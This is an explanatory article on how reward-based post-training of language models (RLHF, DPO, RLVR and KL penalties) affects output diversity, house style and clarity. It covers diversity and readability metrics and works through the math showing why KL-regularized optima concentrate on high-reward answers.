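# Effects of reinforcement learning on stylistic diversity and communication quality in language models

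## How is a language model trained with rewards, and what do style, diversity and clarity mean here?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies train these models in stages to make assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, often using reinforcement learning (RL) in the later stages. In RL, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rewards only approximate what people want from writing. Many users and some researchers think that training on them has made the models' prose more uniform, and some add that the prose has become harder to read.

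### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model approximates the whole range of writing in its source text, so it has no single style of its own and tends to continue in whatever style the prompt suggests. It is also a poor assistant, because it has learned the statistics of text while its users want help with a task. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this problem an objective mismatch in *RLHF Deciphered*.

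In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention Jeb Bush, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

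Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token method as in pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind what became the standard recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired contractors. Later recipes use much more data, and people write less of it. Lambert puts the Tülu 3 set at roughly a million examples, most of them the output of other models such as GPT-4o. By imitating such examples, a model can pick up a style that another company's reward training produced.

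Imitation needs examples, and for many goals it is easier to judge an answer than to write a model one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such judgements. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues, about 40 people, ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. They fitted the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one a person will choose:

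$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers, *r* is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm trained the language model to write answers that score higher. At the largest model size, the contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3, the base model it was trained from, in 85% of comparisons, which helps explain why the method spread.

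### The objective

Nearly all the methods in this field pursue some version of one objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

- π with the subscript θ is the model in training, taken as a probability distribution over possible answers *y* to a prompt *x*; θ stands for its weights.
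- *D* is the collection of training prompts, and 𝔼 means an average: draw a prompt, let the model answer, record the reward *r*, repeat.
- π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually the SFT model.
- *D* with the subscript KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. To estimate it, one samples answers from the model in training, takes the logarithm of how much likelier each answer is now than under the reference, and averages. Two identical distributions give zero.
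- β is the price of moving. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward.

The second term is the KL penalty. If training has made an answer a thousand times likelier than it was under the reference, the penalty for that answer is about 6.9β (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9). Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, so the language model should not stray far from it. The penalty also preserves diversity and keeps the model from converging on a single high-reward answer. People who work with this objective have therefore long regarded a loss of variety as a risk. The objective has an exact solution, the reference distribution reweighted towards high-reward answers, but developers only approach it in practice.

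### What each method rewards

In RLHF, the reward is a prediction of what a particular group of paid judges would choose. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as following the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, and do not claim that it follows "human values" in general. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and the labelers had to guess what those customers wanted. Two labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models matched the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70% of the time. At each of these steps, the score can differ from what a reader would want. According to Lambert, when a model is optimised strongly enough for such a score, the reward keeps rising while quality on independent tests peaks and then falls. Practitioners call this over-optimisation.

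AI feedback replaces some or all of the human judges with a language model. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced the approach for harmfulness. A model compared answers against a list of principles written by the company, so nobody had to label harmful answers by hand. AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference judgement at a dollar or more and an AI judgement at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but heavily biased. An AI judge's bias therefore skews the reward repeatedly in the same direction. A newer variant scores each answer against a rubric, a checklist for that particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to a museum curator, with hard requirements such as "exactly five distinct artifacts" and softer ones for clear communication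 and a consistent format. A rubric can thus make clarity part of the reward, but only as judged by another model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF, including the KL penalty, without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. The proxy is much the same as in RLHF, since the pairs record choices made by people or by a model.

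Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the model of human preferences from the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a simple check that gives ten points if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test. For the school problems, the program extracted the final number and compared it with the known solution. This signal is more reliable than a reward model but much narrower, since a muddled derivation that ends in the right number scores higher than a lucid one with a slip in the last line. The KL penalty may also do little to keep the prose close to the starting model's. With β at 0.1, the strongest setting in the first experiments, a correct answer that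 has become a thousand times more likely loses only about 0.7 of its ten points. *Tulu 3* also found over-optimisation. As the penalty was weakened and the model moved further from its start, average scores across the wider set of benchmarks typically fell.

Developers now combine these methods and no longer apply them in a fixed order. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made RLVR famous, went through SFT, a long RL run, a second SFT on about 800,000 examples (drawn largely from the model's own filtered output) and a second RL run that mixed correctness checks with reward models. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models with RL and then train one final model to match them. Lambert notes that the makers of the leading commercial systems do not publish their full procedures. Researchers who compare finished products can therefore show that two models write alike, but can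 rarely tell which training step caused the similarity. To identify that step, they need open models with a saved copy from each stage.

### Variety, manner and clarity

Complaints about "AI prose" mix up at least three properties of text. Suppose a user asks a model for the opening sentence of a story about a lighthouse, and asks four times:

- The ferry struck the rocks on Tuesday, which was how the village learned that the lamp had gone out.
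- My grandmother kept the light for forty years and hated the sea for all of them.
- "You can't just buy a lighthouse," said the bank manager, who owned two.
- Applicants for the post of keeper should list any previous experience of living alone.

If all four answers instead open with the Tuesday, the ferry and the dead lamp, with a word or two changed each time, per-input diversity (the variety among answers to one prompt) has nearly disappeared. Each sentence is as easy to read as before, and the model may still write in a very different style when someone asks for a cover letter.

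The original four could all end with the same "not X, but Y" construction. The ferry strikes the rocks, "and the silence that followed was not empty, but waiting". The grandmother keeps the light, "and it was not duty, but love". The situations would still differ and be easy to follow. But if the same construction also appears in the cover letter and in the model's advice on sleep, across-input diversity is low, meaning that answers to different prompts share a form. A model's house style is the recurring vocabulary, syntax, formatting and rhetoric by which a reader can recognise its text. Models from rival companies can share a house style, in which case a user who switches between them gains less variety than the number of products suggests.

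Clarity can also decline without any loss of diversity. If the four sentences kept their situations and voices, but the ferry sentence became "Tuesday's was the one they had it from, the rocks having had it first" and the other three became unclear in different ways, the set would be just as varied and still have no common style, but it would be close to useless. It would have lost communication quality, which is how well a text lets its intended reader understand, check and use its content. This depends on the reader. A paragraph that works for a specialist may confuse a newcomer, so a property of the text alone, such as sentence length, is only a rough indication of communication quality.

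Real training stages can also change these properties separately. Lambert prints answers from two successive stages of a Tülu 3 model to the question of what RLHF is. After SFT, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it gave similar information at greater length, with bold labels and numbered lists. The style clearly changed, but a single pair of answers, which Lambert chose to illustrate the point, cannot show whether diversity fell. Readers would have to judge whether the lists help. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, so some change in style is intended.

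### The claim and its weaker relatives

The strong form of the claim to test is that reward training itself reduces variety, imposes a house style and makes writing harder to understand, because it pushes a model towards high scores. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, gives the popular version. It describes a severe loss of diversity as a side effect of RLHF and similar methods, with outputs that "start to sound the same" and models that slide into rhyme when the user has asked for unrhymed verse. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of part of this claim in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They found that RLHF significantly reduced output diversity compared with SFT, but that the RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better. This result does not address clarity.

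The loss may instead come from post-training in general, not from one particular stage. Imitating a large set of polite, well-formed answers could narrow a model's outputs before anyone computes a reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives reason to take this seriously. It follows two lines of models through the same three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR, and finds that diversity collapses at SFT in one line and at DPO in the other.

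Or the cause may lie more in the training data than in any method. In the same two lines, the timing and sharpness of the loss varied with the make-up of the data. The page on Gwern's site also allows for this possibility, claiming that even models without RLHF end up with ChatGPT's habits because so many developers train on text from ChatGPT.

These claims lead to different predictions. If the rewards reduce variety, a copy of the model saved just after the reward stage should be less varied than one saved just before it. If the data reduce variety, the loss should change when researchers swap the dataset and keep the algorithm fixed. DPO is harder to classify because it optimises the same objective as RLHF but involves no RL in the strict sense. A drop in variety at the DPO stage is therefore evidence that training on preferences reduces variety, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning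 does.

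## How are diversity, style and clarity measured?

Researchers measure per-input diversity by sampling several answers to each prompt, scoring each set and averaging the scores over the prompts. They measure across-input diversity by taking one answer to each of many prompts and scoring the whole collection. Both use much the same formulas. These formulas differ mainly in whether they compare the answers' wording, meaning or logic.

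### Wording

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. "The lamp went out" and "the lamp went dark" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.67. If the second answer is "darkness took the beacon", all six differ and the score is 1, although the meaning is the same. A related measure, self-BLEU, averages the n-gram overlap between answers.

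Long texts repeat themselves more than short ones, so distinct-n falls with length. The expectation-adjusted version (EAD) divides by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* computes it as follows and averages over run lengths from one to five:

$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

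*U* is the number of different n-grams, *T* is the total number, and *V* is the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a thousand random draws produce about 990 different items, while 100,000 draws produce only about 43,200, so the formula adjusts for the greater repetition expected in longer texts. The correction is approximate because it treats all items as equally likely, while real writers use "the" far more often than "beacon". Both scores pool the words of all the answers, so repetition within one answer lowers the result just as overlap between answers does.

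### Meaning and logic

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, such that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Semantic diversity is usually one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

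Here *K* is the number of answers and *e* is an embedding. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. Papers often label this score SBERT, after the Sentence-BERT family of embedding models.

Answers that contradict each other may still have very similar embeddings, as with "the keeper lit the lamp" and "the keeper never lit the lamp." To catch contradictions, researchers use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The similarity of a pair is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity. It is near 0 if the answers all imply one another, near 1 if they are logically independent, and above 1 if contradictions predominate. These classifiers were trained on single sentences, so for longer answers *Where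 does output diversity collapse in post-training?* pairs sentences by position, first with first and second with second, even though two essays rarely make their points in the same order. A high score could also reflect either a real range of opinions or an inconsistent model.

### The effective number of answers

An average distance of 0.3 is hard to picture. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a more intuitive scale from ecology, where the diversity of a forest can be expressed as an effective number of species. To compute the Vendi score of *n* answers, one fills an *n*-by-*n* table with the similarity of every pair (each answer has similarity 1 with itself), divides every entry by *n*, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1. When the answers fall into groups of exact duplicates with nothing in common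 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are just the groups' shares of the sample. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model writes four openings for the lighthouse story, and any two have similarity 1 if they tell the same story and 0 otherwise. If the openings form two pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is exp(log 2), or 2. Of the six possible pairs of openings, two are identical and four differ, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. If three openings are duplicates and one is different, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0. The sum in the formula is 0.56, so the score is exp(0.56), or about 1.75. Three of the six pairs differ, so the mean distance is 3/6, or 0.5.

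| Four openings | Vendi score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1 | 0 |
| Three the same, one different | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 2 | 0.67 |
| One pair, two others | 2.83 | 0.83 |
| All different | 4 | 1 |

Friedman and Dieng point out that mean distance becomes less informative as variety grows. If 16 answers fall evenly into two, four or eight groups, the mean distance is 0.53, 0.80 or 0.93 respectively, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8. But the Vendi score is only as reliable as its similarity table. Most studies of language models fill that table using the same embeddings they use for mean distance, so a fall in both scores counts as only one piece of evidence.

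### Do the scores match human judgement?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested automatic measures and human ratings of diversity in two ways. In the first test, language models generated sets of ten answers at different temperatures (a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens). Across three writing tasks, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.76 to 0.91 for distinct n-grams (1 is a perfect match) and 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings, which suggests that temperature mostly changes the surface of the text. In the second test, crowdworkers wrote either five answers with different content or five rewordings of one answer. The correlation with this difference in content was 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct n-grams, 0.59 to 0.77 for Sentence-BERT distance and 0.63 to 0.85 for human ratings.

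Human raters are an imperfect standard too. In pilot runs, they struggled with more than ten answers at a time and gave varied sets lower diversity scores when the writing was poor. Tevet and Berant therefore had them grade the quality of one answer first, then told them to ignore quality when they judged variety.

Poor writing can make some automatic measures overstate diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 measures on sets of four sentences built from the same few words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". In its opening example, a measure based on self-BLEU rated a set of near-paraphrases as more diverse (0.593) than a set with more varied content (0.486). A Vendi score computed from embeddings ranked them correctly, at 1.9 and 2.7. Across the experiment, word-based measures worked well on fluent sentences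 but rated shuffled and nonsensical ones as highly diverse, while embedding-based measures were more reliable. GPT-4o provided the labels for this experiment, and its choices matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time on a sample of 70 pairs, all of them fluent.

Base models ramble and go off topic more often than assistants, so some of their higher measured diversity may be error. Some researchers therefore measure diversity only among correct or good answers.

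Researchers have also not agreed on which embedding-based measure to use. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 measures on three properties: how many groups a collection contains (variety), how evenly the items are spread over the groups (balance), and how far apart the groups lie (disparity). In the lighthouse example, two pairs of duplicates and a three-to-one split have the same variety but differ in balance. They built collections of 10,000 items in which only one property changed at a time. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the true order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, graph entropy had the highest average correlation, 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure responded to just one property, and some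 results changed with the embedding model. The benchmark used very large collections of single sentences, so its ranking may not carry over to a comparison of 16 long answers.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about diversity. On a story-writing task, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that lexical diversity, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning model, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The paper interprets this as the trained model using varied words for much the same content, though repetition within the base model's own stories may also explain part of its low EAD. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation between lexical and semantic diversity across six models (−0.14), so measuring one is not a substitute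 for measuring the other.

### Measuring style

A low across-input diversity score suggests that a model writes everything in the same style, but it doesn't show what that style is. The most direct way to describe the style is to count its features. A parser can find grammatical features, such as passive verbs or nouns made from verbs, and a human or model annotator can mark rhetorical ones, such as the "not X, but Y" construction. Researchers then compare each feature's rate per thousand words with its rate in human texts of the same genre. This comparison covers only the features they chose to count, and a high rate is not necessarily a fault. Some newer measures also cover recurring plots and narrative devices.

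Syntactic templates require no list of features. Researchers replace each word with its part of speech and search for recurring sequences. "The ferry struck the rocks" and "a keeper lit the lamp" both become determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. Short templates like this one are common in English generally, so only longer templates or unusually high rates indicate a distinctive style. Guo and colleagues instead compared whole sentence structures by parsing each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and averaging the distances between trees.

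Excess word frequency measures how much more often a word appears in a large body of text than projected from its use before chatbots. If a word is projected to occur in 10 of every 10,000 scientific abstracts and occurs in 40, the excess is 30. The measure does not show which abstracts a model helped to write, and some of the excess may come from new research topics or from people who picked up the word from chatbots.

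Style embeddings are like sentence embeddings, but they are trained to place texts by the same author close together, rather than texts on the same topic. When Su and colleagues switched to a style embedding, the diversity measures no longer tracked the range of topics in the Wikipedia collections. Likewise, a fall in semantic diversity is not evidence that a model has developed a house style.

An authorship classifier is trained on texts of known origin and then predicts whether a new text was written by a person or by a particular model. With five candidate models, random guessing gives 20% accuracy, so 90% accuracy would show that the models' writing differs recognisably. The differences may be trivial, such as answer length or use of bold type, unless the researcher matches the prompts and strips the formatting. High accuracy also does not rule out a shared style, because five models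 could all differ from human writers in the same way and still have small habits that distinguish them from each other.

### Measuring clarity

The cheapest clarity measures are readability formulas. The Flesch reading-ease score, which dates from 1948, uses only the length of sentences and words, and a higher score means easier text:

$$206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

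Readability formulas can flag long sentences and long words, but they don't measure whether the reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, "The ferry struck the rocks on Tuesday, which was how the village learned that the lamp had gone out" has 19 words and 22 syllables and scores about 90. The garbled version from the previous section, "Tuesday's was the one they had it from, the rocks having had it first", has 14 words and 16 syllables and scores about 96, so the formula rates it as easier even though the reader can't tell what "it" refers to.

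Expert editors can spot that problem. Researchers ask them to rate or revise a text, then count any revisions by type, such as cutting a cliché, removing a repetition or clarifying a reference. The revisions show where a text fails and how to fix it. But editors disagree, and some of their changes are matters of taste. Editors who know the subject may also miss what would puzzle a newcomer.

The most direct test of clarity is to have the intended readers use the text. Suppose a leaflet allows one tablet every four to six hours and no more than four a day, and a patient has taken one at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m. The researcher asks readers when the patient may take the next tablet and how many remain for the day, and records their answers and the time taken. The researcher can also plant an error in an explanation and see whether readers find it. Both accuracy and time are needed, because a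 fast reader may have understood quickly or skimmed. Some people should answer the questions without the text, to show how much they already knew. Such experiments are expensive, and volunteers who expect questions may read more carefully than they would at home.

Language-model judges cost far less and can rate thousands of answers for clarity, but they can be biased. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had randomised the order. To avoid this bias, they had it score each set separately five times and averaged the scores. A clarity judge could have the same bias. It may also follow a dense passage that a human reader cannot, so researchers need to check its ratings against readers' performance.

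A preference vote, in which people pick the better of two answers, measures which answer they prefer overall. Voters weigh clarity together with accuracy, tone, length and completeness, so a less clear answer can still win. In the tablet example, a voter could choose the friendlier or better formatted leaflet and still get the dose wrong, and the vote would not reveal the mistake. The 85% preference for OpenAI's early RLHF model over plain GPT-3 is therefore evidence that its answers were better overall, but weak evidence of how well people understood them.

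Votes on single answers also don't measure variety. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, observed that human evaluation would not catch a model that merely copied sentences from its training data, since each sentence would look fine. They combined human judgements with the model's probabilities to estimate how well an ideal classifier could tell the model's sentences from human ones. Techniques that improved quality, such as lowering the temperature, made the model's text easier to tell from human text because they reduced its diversity.

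### What a fair comparison needs

Temperature can change a diversity score without any training. If a model gives one token four times the probability of another, it picks them in a ratio of 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 10 to 1 at 0.6. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers of the base model recommend 1.0. With these matched settings, the base model's semantic distance was on average 11% lower than with the recommended ones. The recommended settings also discard more of the unlikely tokens, which reduces diversity, so the 11% doesn't measure the effect of temperature alone. A careful study reports results for both, because matched settings isolate the effect of training and recommended settings are closer to what users get.

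Output length needs similar care because post-training often makes answers longer. Guo and colleagues drew a fixed sample of 40,000 n-grams for each lexical score, so that longer answers would not give a model more room to repeat itself. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two tasks whose answers had similar average lengths, 137 and 142 words, but very different semantic distances, 0.13 and 0.26. These figures show that length does not explain differences between tasks, but they are averages over all the models, so we can't tell from them whether a checkpoint that writes longer answers scores differently on the same task.

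Prompt format is harder to keep the same across models. An assistant model is trained to use a chat format, with markers for whose turn it is, while a base model is trained to continue plain text. If each model gets its usual format, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format. Running the assistant model in both formats helps separate these effects. With reasoning models, researchers also have to decide whether to score the reasoning or only the final answer.

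The number of answers sampled limits how high some measures can go. A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers, so a score from 16 answers is not comparable with one from 100. Small samples also miss rare answers. If a model gives an unusual answer one time in 20, a set of 16 will not include it 44% of the time.

A human baseline shows how much variety a task allows. People translating the same sentence have less freedom than people writing stories from the same prompt, so Guo and colleagues plotted human reference texts beside the models' output for each of their five tasks. The baseline also depends on how many people wrote the texts. Sixteen stories by sixteen people will probably vary more than sixteen by one person, and individual authors, like models, have recognisable styles. A model that is less varied than a crowd may be no less varied than a single writer, but it may serve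 millions of users who would otherwise have written differently from one another.

Even open models do not always come with matched checkpoints, copies that differ only in one training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* used Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from Ai2 with a reasoning line and a direct-answer line. The direct-answer line began its SFT from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model, so the difference between the base model and the direct-answer SFT model reflects two rounds of SFT on different datasets.

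## Why does maximising a reward narrow what a model writes?

Reward training can reduce a model's variety even when the reward is accurate. The objective scores each answer separately, so an answer gets the same reward whether the model writes it once or a thousand times. If one style scores slightly higher than the others, using it more often raises the average reward, and only the KL penalty limits the shift. The size of the shift depends on the penalty's weight, β, relative to the differences in reward.

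### The distribution that scores best

For a single prompt, the objective from the first section becomes a sum over answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, take the reference probabilities, multiply each by exp(*r*/β), and divide by the total *Z* so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

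Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. When we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Perfect training would reach π\* whatever the algorithm.

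Suppose the reference model answers a prompt in three styles, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first style earns 0.1 more reward than the other two. Suppose also that the reward correctly reflects readers' slight preference for the first style. The table shows the optimal share of each style for several values of β. The last column gives the Vendi score, calculated from the three shares as if the styles were completely different from one another.

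| β | First style | Second style | Third style | Effective number of styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 2.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 2.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.05 |

At β = 0.02, a slight preference has removed nearly all the variety, because the KL penalty for dropping a style is so small. A model that used only the first style would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the reference, because each of its answers would be twice as likely as before. At β = 0.02 the penalty for this is 0.014, while the average reward rises by 0.05. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.069, which is more than the gain in reward, so the best choice is a mixture.

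If all three styles earn the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same number, so their shares stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for any β. A style that was rare in the reference model therefore stays rare, even if it is good.

The optimum can also be more varied than the reference. If the third style earns the extra 0.1 instead, the shares at β = 0.1 are 0.37, 0.22 and 0.40, and the effective number of styles rises to 2.91 because the reward offsets the reference model's preference for the first style. But at β = 0.02, the third style's share reaches 97%, and most of the variety is lost.

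### Common settings and concentrated targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that developers often choose settings for which even a perfectly trained model would lack variety. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability, and ask whether the optimum meets that standard. The *Z* in the formula cancels when we compare two answers, which leaves

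$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their final probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards. With β at 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Reward models give almost every answer a slightly different score, so at this β the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers.

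The formula also gives the β at which two answers with different rewards become equally likely. In the version of the example where the third style is better, this β is 0.1/log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.11. The third style is more likely than the common first style only when β is below that value. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with two high-reward regions, one common and one rarer but better. The rule predicted a switch in preference at a β of about 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

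In RLVR, every correct answer normally receives the same reward. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a mathematics problem are wrong, 30% are correct by a familiar derivation and 20% are correct by a less familiar one. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β at 0.1, the optimum contains about one wrong answer in 22,000, and the two derivations still appear in a ratio of 60 to 40. Lowering β removes more errors but does not change that ratio. When rewards are equal, any high concentration in the optimum must therefore come from the reference model. This explains why RLVR does not restore variety among correct answers, but not why it would reduce it.

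In practice, training can reduce diversity even when different answers earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output either "1" or "2" in a fixed format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run of the ordinary method, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually "1", which had been more likely at the start. The optimum would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process must have contributed to the loss of diversity.

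The same paper contains a much milder case. The researchers trained another small Qwen model on real user prompts, scored its answers with a reward model, and tested it on creative questions. One of their algorithms was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With GRPO, the reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the length-adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.413 to 0.497, and the number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed (4.01 and 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25). A factor of 10⁴³ would apply if training ran to the optimum, but real runs usually stop long before that.

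### Forward and reverse KL

A KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over answers from the model in training, while forward KL averages over answers from the reference model. When one fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. This is why textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and why some researchers have proposed forward KL to preserve variety.

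GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this intuition can mislead. The bell curve has to choose because it cannot take the shape of two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match such a target closely, and then minimising either divergence leads to the same place. More importantly, a penalty in an RL objective also helps to define the target. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum is

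$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not carry over automatically.

In the original three-style example, where the first style's reward is ahead by 0.1, the forward-KL formula gives that style 71% at β = 0.1, 91% at β = 0.02 and 99.5% at β = 0.001. Under reverse KL, the other two styles have a combined share below 10⁻⁴³ at β = 0.001. Forward KL preserves far more of the minority styles, but one style still dominates when β is low. With equal rewards, both penalties leave the shares unchanged. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026)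 concludes that, under common settings, both penalties tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, are more optimistic about changing the penalty. Their method uses other divergences, computed on samples from the initial model, and they report that it maintains broad coverage of solutions. On mathematics and database-query tasks, it raised both the single-attempt success rate and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The two papers are easier to reconcile if they differ in how much coverage they require. A solution with a 9% share will likely turn up within a few dozen attempts, but a user who reads one answer will usually see the dominant one.

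### Every answer stays possible

More reassuringly, the same formula implies that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this point in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which trains one model to write faulty reasoning steps against another that detects them, and uses KL penalties partly to avoid mode collapse. The result holds because the formula multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, and the product of two positive numbers is positive. Language models meet the condition because the function that turns their scores into token probabilities never returns exactly zero.

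This is consistent with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, because guaranteeing that every style keeps a probability above zero does not guarantee that the probability is high. In the example at β = 0.02, the second and third styles keep a combined share of 0.7%, so a user who samples 16 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing only the first style. At β = 0.001, nobody would ever see the other two, although their probabilities are still positive.

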